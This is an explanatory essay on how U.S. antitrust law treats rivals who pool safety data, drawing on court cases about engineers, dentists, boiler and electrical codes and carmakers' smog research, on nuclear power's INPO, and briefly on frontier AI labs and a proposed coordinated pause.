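# Antitrust and the Sharing of Safety Data in Nuclear Power, Aviation, Chemicals and Healthcare

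## What antitrust law asks of rivals who share safety information

In safety data pooling, several firms give incident, near-miss or performance data to a common body, which analyses the data and shares the lessons with all of them. American nuclear utilities have had their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), since 1979. Airlines pool data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). Chemical companies share lessons through the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), which the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded after the Bhopal disaster. Hospitals have their own versions. The newest participants are the frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them exchange safety and security information through a non-profit,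 the Frontier Model Forum.

Serious accidents are rare at any one firm, so firms learn faster by pooling safety data than by studying only their own records. Pooling raises a legal difficulty because the members of a pool are, at least nominally, competitors, and American courts and enforcement agencies are suspicious of understandings between competitors.

### Section 1 and its two tests

The most important rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890), which makes illegal every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Read literally, it would outlaw all contracts, since any contract restrains the people who sign it. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged this in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) and described the two tests that courts use instead of the literal text.

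Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements without studying the industry because the harm to competition is so plain. Price fixing and market allocation are the standard examples, as Felstead (2026) notes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. Proving that a fixed price was fair is no defense. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which requires the court to examine the business, the history of the restraint and the reasons for it, and then decide whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Where the harm is evident from the nature of the agreement, courts can take a "quick look", skipping the detailed market study and turning straight to the defendants' justification.

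The Supreme Court has said explicitly that courts applying the rule of reason may consider only the effect on competition. Despite the rule's name, a defendant cannot win with just any reasonable argument. Whether competition is good for a given industry is a question for Congress.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a company that decides on its own to delay a product, publish its accident record or turn down a risky customer. Unilateral acts and agreements can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Felstead suggests that a bare promise to stop competing might count as a unilateral act. A promise to assist begins to look like an agreement, because the other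 project would presumably have to accept the help. The agreement requirement gives safety bodies little protection, because firms join them, sign their terms and vote on their rules, and the Supreme Court has treated an association's code of ethics as an agreement among its members.

Several kinds of plaintiff can enforce the rule. The Justice Department sues under the Sherman Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge the same conduct under its own statute, which forbids unfair methods of competition. States can sue for money, and state antitrust laws provide further claims. A person or firm that has lost money because of the agreement can sue for treble damages, which are three times the proven loss, plus a reasonable attorney's fee. Private plaintiffs are probably the main concern for a safety body, because officials can choose to leave a useful program alone, while a supplier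 that lost its biggest customer has no reason to.

### Four activities, and how risky each one is

A safety body can raise antitrust questions when it does any of four things: exchange information among its members, get them to limit output or delay a product, exclude somebody, or set a standard. One organisation may do all four in an afternoon, so the analysis should focus on what the members are doing at a given moment, whatever the organisation calls itself.

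Agreements to limit output or delay a product carry by far the most risk. Felstead discusses a "coordinated pause", in which AI labs would notify one another when a model fails a safety threshold and would all stop developing models of that type until they had dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks this could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as an output restriction, which is at the core of what the Sherman Act forbids. Careful drafting cannot remove the problem, because the measure works by having every participant delay its product at the same time. AI companies seem to see the risk. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, they have sought antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to AI development. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both exemptions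 and more safety regulation.

Exclusion is harder to rank because so much depends on the facts. A safety body excludes a firm when it refuses the firm membership, withholds its lessons or denies a seal of approval that buyers insist on. Lawyers call a joint refusal to deal a group boycott, and older cases treated boycotts as illegal per se. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court said per se treatment is generally limited to cases in which firms with market power boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor. Courts judge other refusals under the rule of reason.

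Standards are mostly welcome. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, refers in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* to a longstanding consensus that standard-setting bodies are good for competition because they help new technology to spread. But a standard can also shut out competitors, since a product that fails it may lose the market, and the people who wrote the standard may sell the rival product. One antitrust expert surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards on the pretext of safety, and plaintiffs have won cases against safety bodies on such grounds.

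The remaining activity is exchanging information, which is what safety data pooling consists of. Rivals who know each other's current prices, costs and production plans can coordinate without ever discussing it. According to ITIF, the danger of an exchange depends on whether the data is strategic or routine, current or historical, and specific to one company or aggregated and anonymous. Accident data is seldom strategic. Knowing that a type of valve sticks in the cold, or that crews misread a certain runway sign, does not help a rival fix prices. Each recipient decides alone how to repair its own equipment and goes on competing as before. Simply exchanging accident data therefore carries the least risk of the four activities.

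For years the federal antitrust agencies also offered a safe harbour for exchanges of information, written for healthcare but relied on by firms in other industries too. A third party had to manage the collection, and the data had to be more than three months old. Each statistic had to combine data from at least five participants, none accounting for more than 25% of its weight, in a way that kept participants from identifying one another's figures. The Justice Department withdrew the healthcare statements in 2023, and the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in 2024, but the criteria still describe fairly well what a cautious lawyer would like to see.

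Old, averaged and anonymous data is the easiest to defend in court, but preventing the next accident often requires recent details about a specific pump or software version. Recent reports can also reveal commercial information. A rival can estimate a plant's output from the length of its outage, or learn that an unreleased product exists from a report of an incident during testing. De-identification, which removes details that would reveal the firm or person behind a record, solves part of this problem. It works less well in a pool of five members who all know each other's equipment.

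### Why safety is not a defence

If a safety body restrains competition, its members may argue that they did it to protect the public. Two Supreme Court cases show how weak that defense is.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers, who designed projects such as bridges, airports and factories for a fee. Its code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. An engineer could not give a client any price information that would allow a comparison until the client had chosen an engineer, and had to withdraw if the client insisted. The Justice Department sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but defended the rule on safety grounds. It argued that bidding would push fees down, and that low fees would tempt engineers into cheap, careless design that endangered the public.

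This argument has some merit, and the Supreme Court accepted that there is some risk of competition leading some suppliers to sell a defective product. The trial court had made no finding on whether bidding had ever led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need one. The ban could protect the public in the way the Society described only if it kept prices up, so the defence confirmed the charge. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also held that engineering's direct bearing on public safety made no difference. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft components can all cause serious harm, the Court pointed out, and an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. An industry that believes competition is bad for it can ask Congress for an exemption, as farm cooperatives and insurers have successfully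 done.

The dentists' case began in the 1970s, when dental insurers tried to contain costs by paying only for the least expensive adequate treatment. To check that claims met this standard, they asked dentists to send x-rays with the claim forms. The Indiana Federation of Dentists forbade its members to send them. The Federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists in the Anderson area and about two thirds of the dentists in and around Lafayette. Insurers there could not get the x-rays. The FTC ordered the Federation to stop. In its defence, the Federation argued that an x-ray alone is a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on x-rays would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed.

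A unanimous Supreme Court recognised this as the engineers' argument again, that customers who get the information they ask for will make dangerous choices. The Court rejected it as a matter of law and added that the evidence did not support it either. The FTC did not need an elaborate study of market power, because it had shown that insurers in those towns actually went without the x-rays. The Federation also claimed that its conduct fitted Indiana's own policy. Even if true, this would not have made it immune, because the doctrine of state-action immunity protects private collusion that fits a state's policy only when the state actively supervises it.

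The dentists lost for withholding information from customers, whereas a safety pool spreads information among firms. But pools usually promise confidentiality, and if members agreed to keep customers from learning about the members' own accidents, they would begin to resemble the Federation. A confidentiality rule is much easier to defend if it covers only what other members have contributed and leaves each firm free to disclose its own record.

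The decisions leave more room for sharing safety data than their rhetoric suggests. In the dentists' case the Court looked for "some countervailing procompetitive virtue", such as greater efficiency in providing goods and services. In the engineers' case it listed safety, along with quality, service and durability, among the things that competition improves. Members of a pool can therefore argue that shared accident data lets each of them offer a safer product at a lower cost than it could alone, and so improves competition. They can also cite a footnote in the engineers' opinion, where the Court observed that lower courts had upheld marketing restraints related to product safety, provided that the restraints had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served the seller's main purpose of protecting the public from harm or itself from liability.

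The drawback of this argument is that if firms compete on safety, an agreement about how much safety to offer is an agreement about a term of competition. The Court regards a refusal to compete on the package of services as no better than a refusal to compete on price. Members take little legal risk when they tell each other what went wrong, but more when they agree on what all of them will do about it.

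The reach of the engineers' case is still disputed. The Chamber of Commerce asked its experts about agreements between AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. One replied that the decision arguably bars agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all, while another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. The answer may decide whether an agreed slowdown is lawful. It matters much less for a pool of accident reports, because if the pool does not reduce competition, there is no lost competition to weigh against the safety benefit.

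### What protects a safety body instead

Since a good purpose will not protect a safety body, it needs some feature of the industry, the body itself or the law that lowers the antitrust risk of pooling safety data. Such a feature can be called a protective condition, and there are six main kinds.

- No competition to restrain. If each firm has its own territory and its own captive customers, an agreement among them takes little away from anybody.
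- Government participation. Officials in the room can see what the firms exchange, which makes a secret bargain harder to strike, though their presence does not by itself make an agreement lawful.
- Immunity, a legal rule that bars some or all liability for conduct that would otherwise be actionable.
- Privilege, a legal rule that keeps material out of evidence or discovery but does not make the underlying conduct lawful.
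- Conduct rules, by which the body limits what members may discuss and who may see their data.
- A weak commercial stake. Where customers do not choose between firms on safety, safety data gives the firms little to coordinate.

Firms in any industry can also use two federal procedures, both weaker than immunity. One is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the Department remains free to act later. Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) warns that the letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The Department issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, then let the program lapse, and announced its return on July 8, 2026.

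The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, which Congress first passed in 1984 in a narrower form, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint ventures for purposes that include collecting, exchanging and analyzing research or production information. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of its written agreement faces actual instead of treble damages. The Act does not protect agreements that restrict the members' own production or marketing, so it would not cover a coordinated pause.

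## Safety cooperation that ended in antitrust liability

Companies and governments have brought antitrust suits over gas-burner tests, a boiler code, an electrical code and research into car exhaust. All four activities had a safety or public health purpose, and each case concerned something the participants did beyond learning from one another. Two ended in jury verdicts worth millions of dollars. In another, the Supreme Court ruled only that the lawsuit could go ahead, and the remaining case was settled without any admission of wrongdoing.

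### Safety seals and safety codes

Radiant Burners, of Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas distributors, pipeline companies and burner manufacturers, tested burners and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice but did not get the seal. It sued the association and ten members, including Peoples Gas Light & Coke, for treble damages. According to the complaint, the tests had no objective standard, competing manufacturers influenced the results, and Radiant's burner was safer than some that had passed. The complaint also said that gas distributors refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. This could reduce Radiant's sales more than the lack of a seal alone, because few people will buy a burner they cannot get gas for.

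The lower courts dismissed the case because Radiant had not shown that the public suffered, since plenty of other burners were on sale. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the alleged refusal to supply gas was enough to state a claim, even if the victim was a single small manufacturer. The Court ruled only on the complaint, so it did not find that anybody had rigged the tests, and it awarded no money.

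The boiler case went much further. A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so boilers have a low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel when the water drops too far. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades when Hydrolevel began selling one with a short time delay, which kept bubbling water from shutting the boiler down unnecessarily. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won Brooklyn Union Gas's business from McDonnell & Miller.

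Forty-six states had adopted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply. It went out on ASME stationery, signed by a staff member, and implied that time delays were dangerous, although a cutoff with a delay is safe if it sits high enough on the boiler. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's time-delay cutoff failed the code.

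When Hydrolevel complained, ASME replied that the code did not forbid time delays, but added a warning that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although ASME had gained nothing from the scheme and its own investigation had failed to uncover James's part in it. The majority reasoned that an organisation must answer for people who appear to speak with its authority. The trial court had awarded about $7.5 million, which an appeals court found excessive. After a retrial on damages, ASME settled for $4.75 million. The two companies whose officers had run the scheme had settled earlier for about a sixth of that in total, McDonnell & Miller for $725,000 and Hardin's employer,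 an insurance company, for $75,000.

Justice Powell, dissenting, noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and thought it wrong that one fraudulent answer should expose the whole society to crippling damages. The majority answered that only ASME could police its committees, and noted that ASME had since begun to publish its interpretations. The Court also said the case did not involve a good-faith interpretation "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". A committee that makes an honest mistake is in a better position than ASME was, though the Court did not say how much better.

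ASME lost because two people misused its procedures, but the defendants in the electrical case lost even though they had followed the safety body's rules. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. The code allowed steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, asked the association to allow plastic as well. One of the association's professional panels approved the proposal, which then needed only a simple majority at the 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to pack the meeting with new members who were there only to vote against the proposal, and it was defeated.

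A jury found Allied Tube liable and awarded $3.8 million, which was trebled to $11.4 million, according to Circuit Judge Lumbard's opinion in the appeal. Allied Tube relied on an established immunity for people who ask the government to restrain trade. It argued that because so many governments adopt the code, persuading the association was in effect lobbying them. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) because the association was a private body whose members included businesses with an economic interest in the outcome. Following the association's rules to the letter did not protect Allied Tube, because those rules did too little to stop interested members from deciding the result. A safety body therefore needs conduct rules that deal with conflicts of interest, as well as an accurate vote count.

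### The carmakers' joint research on smog

In the early 1950s it became clear that cars contributed to smog in Los Angeles. California officials pressed the industry to act, and the carmakers set up a joint programme to measure emissions, develop devices to reduce them and work out how to test those devices. In 1955 they signed a cross-licence that let each company use the others' emission-control patents free of charge. General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), which the other large carmakers joined, presented this cooperation as a response to official pressure at a time when no law required emission controls and buyers did not want them. The devices made a car more expensive and affected its performance. According to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, the federal government had also encouraged the joint work.

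On January 10, 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed to eliminate all competition among themselves in developing and installing emission controls.

Fifteen states later brought a suit that closely followed the federal one. Their complaint, the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), alleged that the carmakers had agreed to install new equipment only on a common date and had tried to push that date back at least three times. One delay involved a simple device that feeds unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. The companies could have fitted it nationally on 1962 models, and some were willing to, but in 1961 they allegedly agreed to wait for the 1963 models. *Time* put the cost of the device at $5 to $10 per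 car. In late 1962 and 1963, the states said, the companies agreed to delay an improved version that California was about to make mandatory. They also allegedly agreed to limit publicity about their research and to insist that any outside inventor who licensed a patent to one of them offer the others equally good terms.

Sharing inventions under the cross-licence gave each company less reason to develop a better device quickly, because its rivals could copy it for nothing. Agreeing on an installation date also removed the risk that one company would go first. From 1965 federal law required the regulator to consider technological feasibility when setting emission standards, so one company that fitted a device would have helped to show that all of them could.

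Customers were indifferent to emissions, so the controls cost money without bringing in extra sales, and every carmaker stood to gain if all of them waited. Such a weak commercial stake usually protects a safety body, but here it made matters worse. It probably protects a pool that only exchanges lessons, but gives little protection once members start to discuss when they will spend money on a remedy.

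The carmakers denied all the allegations. They said that industry and government had to cooperate on problems such as finding a workable way to measure emissions. They also noted that they had fitted crankcase controls in California from the 1961 models, two model years before the state required it. That does not fully answer the charge, which concerned the 1962 models sold in the rest of the country, but it suggests that the first alleged delay lasted one model year rather than a decade.

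The parties proposed a consent decree in September 1969, and the judge entered it on October 29 without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing, so no court decided who was right. The government had not asked for damages. Attorney General John Mitchell said that litigating the case could have taken ten years. The judge said that the case rested on a "novel and unadjudicated theory".

The decree, which the states attached to the State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), is the closest thing in these cases to a set of rules for joint safety research. It barred the companies from agreeing to delay installation of emission controls or restrict publicity. They also could not exchange confidential information about applied research on those controls, or file joint statements with regulators about whether they could meet a standard unless the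 agency authorised it in writing. They could still share basic research on the causes and effects of emissions, methods of testing and measurement, and anything already published.

The technical reports the carmakers exchanged help explain why the government drew the line there. Most have harmless titles, on subjects such as how to measure nitric oxide or set an engine's idle speed. But in December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester each presented their emission controls for the 1970 models to a joint panel that also handled test methods. These were future product plans, which worry antitrust lawyers far more than test methods do.

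Seventeen more antitrust suits followed the government's, many of them brought by states and cities. By the time of a 1973 ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the plaintiffs had conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, although delay was the most damaging of the original allegations.

After thirteen years, the government no longer objected to the carmakers sharing research, but it still objected to their agreeing to delay installation. The Justice Department and the carmakers agreed not to renew the decree, and the judge approved. In 1981 the judge withdrew that approval because, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), they had not followed the procedure Congress requires for relaxing such a decree. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then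 dropped the ban on exchanging confidential research and expressly allowed lawful joint research and development. It kept in place for another five years the ban on agreements to delay installation.

The European Commission reached a similar view in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million under EU competition law. In technical meetings, the two companies had agreed with Daimler on the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. The three had also assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

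### What triggered liability, and what did not

None of these plaintiffs won or settled a case because companies had pooled accident records. Radiant, Hydrolevel and Indian Head all complained of exclusion, and the last two said competitors had used their influence over a standard to exclude them. The American and European carmakers faced antitrust cases over agreements to hold back emissions-control technology. The hospital case *Patrick v. Burget* also concerned exclusion, since doctors had used peer review against a competing surgeon.

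The 1969 decree comes closest to a counterexample because for a time it forbade an exchange of information. It restricted the exchange of confidential engineering work on products that the companies were about to sell, but left them free to share findings about the hazard itself. Exchanging data can be illegal even without any exclusion or delay, but the Justice Department's 1990s lawsuit against airlines over such an exchange concerned fares rather than safety data.

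The pattern fits the theory that accident data carries little antitrust risk, but it does not prove it. These few cases were picked because they went badly. They cannot show how often safety cooperation leads to a lawsuit, since nobody has counted the organizations that operated for decades without one. Two of the American cases never produced a finding of liability, and it is too early to know what the 2026 suit against AI labs will add.

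The lack of suits over accident data may also be due more to a lack of suitable plaintiffs than to the law. Radiant, Hydrolevel and Indian Head had each lost sales and could identify the people responsible. A pool that gives the same lessons to all its members rarely creates such a victim. If it made its members slightly less careful about safety, the people harmed would be customers or bystanders, who would struggle to prove what the companies would have done otherwise. The plaintiffs in the smog cases had that problem, even though several were state governments. No court in these cases was asked to decide whether pooling accident data is lawful.

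Many existing pools also have some of the protective conditions, so their clean records are weak evidence of how an unprotected pool would fare. Court records also omit cooperation that companies gave up or never started. The carmakers said that once the government had sued, their engineers could not keep working together without appearing to flout the antitrust laws, and that the uncertainty would have slowed progress on emissions. The worry is plausible, although they had an obvious interest in raising it, and a company may well stop sharing long before a court orders it to.

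## Nuclear power: utilities that did not compete, and their common safety body

INPO is more involved in its members' operations than most safety bodies. It sends one utility's staff to inspect another's plant, grades the plant, lets an insurer read its reports and can suspend a member that ignores its advice. Firms in most industries would want an antitrust lawyer's opinion before agreeing to any of this. The nuclear utilities faced less antitrust risk because they barely competed with one another when they founded INPO.

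### How INPO works

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under John Kemeny recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well as obeying the regulations, and the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every organisation responsible for building or running a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. Utility executives make up its board. Members fund INPO through dues based on how many plants and reactors they have, and lend it about a third of its technical staff, typically for 18 to 24 months.

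About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 INPO staff and employees of other utilities evaluates each plant. They look at operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training, and watch the operators handle simulated emergencies. They judge the plant against standards that INPO writes with the industry's help and that are often stricter than federal regulations. The utility receives a report on its strengths and weaknesses and replies with the corrections it plans to make, and the next team checks whether it made them.

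INPO also grades each plant. In 1983 it began giving chief executives an overall assessment of their plants, which later became a number from 1 (excellent) to 5 (safety margin substantially reduced). The chief executive hears the grade privately when the visit ends, along with any impressions the team considers too subjective for the written report. By 2007 INPO had not given a 5 for more than a decade.

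INPO has no legal authority over its members, so it relies on pressure. If a utility will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility. It had never done so by 2007, but said that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. Many members buy property insurance, and cover for the cost of replacement power, from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities sponsor. Those members have authorised INPO to show NEIL their evaluation reports. NEIL checks the reports for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant, so a poor evaluation can hurt a utility financially even if INPO imposes no penalty.

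Between visits, plants must tell INPO about equipment failures, human errors and other events that others could learn from. In 2007 they were sending in more than 2,000 entries a year, or 30 to 40 per plant, typically within 50 days of the event. INPO's analysts pick out the events that could happen elsewhere and send reports on them to all members. Members must act on the recommendations in the most serious category of report, and evaluation teams check that they have. One plant found cylinder damage that could have disabled an emergency diesel generator, and other plants were able to inspect their own generators before any failed.

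INPO also runs the system for accrediting training programmes, though an independent board makes the decisions. Each panel has five members, at most two of whom may come from utilities. In 2006 the board renewed accreditation for 148 of the 160 programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two plants, on probation. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) that accreditation is INPO's only activity tied directly to federal regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the plants, accepts accreditation as a way of meeting its own training requirements.

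In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year, and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. INPO attributes much of this improvement to its members' efforts and its own support. Regulation and plant ownership also changed over those years, so the figures don't show how much INPO contributed. But because output rose, it is hard to argue that INPO held it back, as a cartel would normally try to do.

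### The regulator and the secrecy of INPO's reports

INPO and the NRC do overlapping work under an agreement meant to keep them separate. INPO briefs the NRC on general matters, gives it access to a database of equipment failures and lets NRC staff observe some activities. It keeps its dealings with each utility private but encourages plants to show their evaluations to the NRC. If INPO learns of a defect that federal rules require somebody to report, it must make sure the NRC hears about it.

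GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the arrangement in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Since August 1990 the NRC had required its inspectors to read INPO's evaluation of their plant, but they could not take a copy or base regulatory action on it. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. However, the NRC had cut back one type of special inspection in the early 1980s because INPO was doing similar work.

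The auditors were more critical of how the NRC handled warnings. The NRC issued about 90 public notices a year to alert plants to possible safety problems. Over two years it dropped about 12 others because INPO had already told the industry. One of the dropped notices concerned relief valves that three plants had set incorrectly. INPO's warning went to every utility but not to the public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

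INPO defended its secrecy by arguing that utilities and their employees would be less candid if outsiders could read the reports, and that a utility facing public criticism would concentrate on meeting the legal minimum. The argument is plausible for evaluations, which measure a plant against a standard that hardly any plant fully meets. It seems weaker for a warning about a valve, especially since utilities already have to report many such problems to the NRC, which publishes their reports.

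The courts had to decide whether the NRC could keep the event reports secret. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information. Under the test courts then used, information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The group had a good argument that the NRC would not lose the information, because it could order the utilities to hand it over.

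In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), after eight years of litigation, the full D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the old test for information that the government requires people to submit, but adopted an easier one for information they volunteer, which is confidential if its supplier would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met this test because INPO gave them to the NRC voluntarily and did not publish them.

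The group warned that agencies and industries would arrange "voluntary" reporting to keep the public from seeing information that an agency could have demanded. It alleged that the NRC had planned much broader mandatory reporting until INPO offered to manage a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers to make as much information public as possible. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, dissented, objecting that a company could now make information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, it rejected the requirement of substantial competitive harm even for information that companies must submit, so INPO's position is probably stronger now.

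The ruling protects INPO only from requests under one statute. It does not create a privilege, so a court could still order INPO to produce its reports in a lawsuit. Members promise to avoid involving INPO's documents in litigation, but this does not bind people who sue them. The exemption also does not prevent the Justice Department from demanding the reports in an antitrust investigation.

Secrecy can add to the antitrust risk. INPO's members agree not to distribute evaluation reports outside their own companies, apparently including reports on their own plants. This loosely resembles the Indiana dentists' agreement to withhold x-rays. The resemblance is only loose because a monopoly utility's customers could not have switched supplier even if INPO had graded its reactors badly.

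### No exemption, and little competition to restrain

INPO seems to have done all this without any special antitrust protection. No published source appears to show that it ever sought or received an exemption or a business review letter. The Department of Justice's *Digest Of Business Reviews Association/Company Index 1968-2015* has no entry for INPO, although it lists the utilities' research institute, a company set up to design advanced reactors and two alliances of nuclear operators. The index covers only letters the Department issued, so INPO could have made a request and withdrawn it.

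Nuclear utilities have no general exemption from antitrust law either. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held a regulated utility liable under the Sherman Act for refusing to sell or transmit power to towns that wanted to run their own electricity systems. The NRC also used to conduct its own antitrust reviews, and Callan (1997) asked its commissioners to approve a plan for them.

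INPO has some rules that bear on competition. Members may use what they learn to improve nuclear operations but not "to gain commercial advantage", and INPO considers information about costs and power marketing unsuitable for sharing. These rules are shorter than the meeting rules that many trade associations adopt, and INPO does not appear to have published a separate antitrust policy.

INPO would also have struggled to meet the old safe harbour's criteria on the age and anonymity of data. It wants event reports within weeks, and those reports can name the plant. In 2002 it sent all members a report on serious corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and told them to have their managers discuss it as a case study. Removing the plant's name would have made that exercise much less useful.

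The utilities' best protection against antitrust claims was that they barely competed with one another. In 1979 a typical utility generated electricity, owned the wires and had the exclusive right to supply the homes and businesses in its territory. A state commission set its rates to cover its costs plus a reasonable return on its investment. A household in Chicago could not buy electricity from Duke Power in North Carolina, so Duke lost no customers if its engineers showed Chicago's utility how to avoid a shutdown. Nor could the two companies use the conversation to fix prices, because regulators had already set them. The utilities also had an interest in sharing, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

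Exclusive territories did not remove every antitrust risk. Utilities sold some power to one another, and as *Otter Tail* showed, they could compete to supply whole towns. They also bought many of the same pumps, valves and services. A supplier that lost sales after INPO criticised its product would be in much the same position as Hydrolevel, the maker of boiler cutoffs. Its complaint would concern competition among suppliers, so it would not matter that INPO's members did not compete for customers.

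### The Justice Department's letter on STARS

In July 2012 the Justice Department gave its view of a smaller group of nuclear operators, seven companies that wanted to form the STARS Alliance. Each company ran one plant, and all seven plants used pressurised water reactors of similar design and age. The plants were Palo Verde in Arizona, Diablo Canyon and San Onofre in California, Comanche Peak and the South Texas Project in Texas, Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas.

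According to the Department of Justice, the companies proposed to share best practices, staff, parts and equipment, and to plan together for emergencies. They also wanted to coordinate their responses to the new requirements the NRC adopted after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. No member had to take part in any activity. The plan excluded joint purchasing of goods and services and any purchase or sale of electricity, and it barred members from sharing competitively sensitive information about prices or marketing.

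The Department said it did not intend to challenge the alliance, mainly because most of the members did not compete. They sold electricity in separate parts of the country, and all the members together had only 13 of the 104 commercial reactors then operating in the United States. In two cases, presumably in California and Texas, a pair of members had reactors in the same regional transmission system. The Department concluded that even there the reactors were unlikely to affect the price.

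This follows from how wholesale electricity markets work. The market operator accepts offers from generators, cheapest first, until it has enough power to meet demand. The last offer it accepts sets the clearing price, which applies to everybody. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner usually keeps it running and offers its power at a low price. The clearing price normally comes from a plant that costs more to run, often one that burns gas. The Department of Justice's *Digest of Business Reviews* records that STARS members did not set the clearing price even in the few areas where they competed.

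The Department also said that lower costs, fewer outages or "increased safety" could make the cooperation good for competition, as quoted in *DOJ Has No Current Plan to Challenge Nuclear Power Plant Operators Proposal* (Assam, 2012). This does not conflict with the Supreme Court's ruling against the engineers, because the Department counted safety as a benefit of an arrangement it already thought harmless. Its letter therefore does not show how much harm to competition a gain in safety could justify.

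The Department of Justice (1996) had cleared an earlier alliance, the Utilities Service Alliance, in a similar letter. Its eight founding members, which accounted for about 7% of American nuclear power, wanted to lend one another staff and equipment, buy supplies together and combine some internal functions. Their code of conduct barred any discussion of electricity prices, marketing or output plans, and the alliance would stop admitting members once its members owned 38 of the country's 109 reactors, or 35%. The limit addressed the risk that a group buying too large a share of an industry's supplies could force suppliers' prices down. In December 2012 the Department also allowed STARS to buy eight categories of goods and services jointly, partly because its members bought less than 20% of each.

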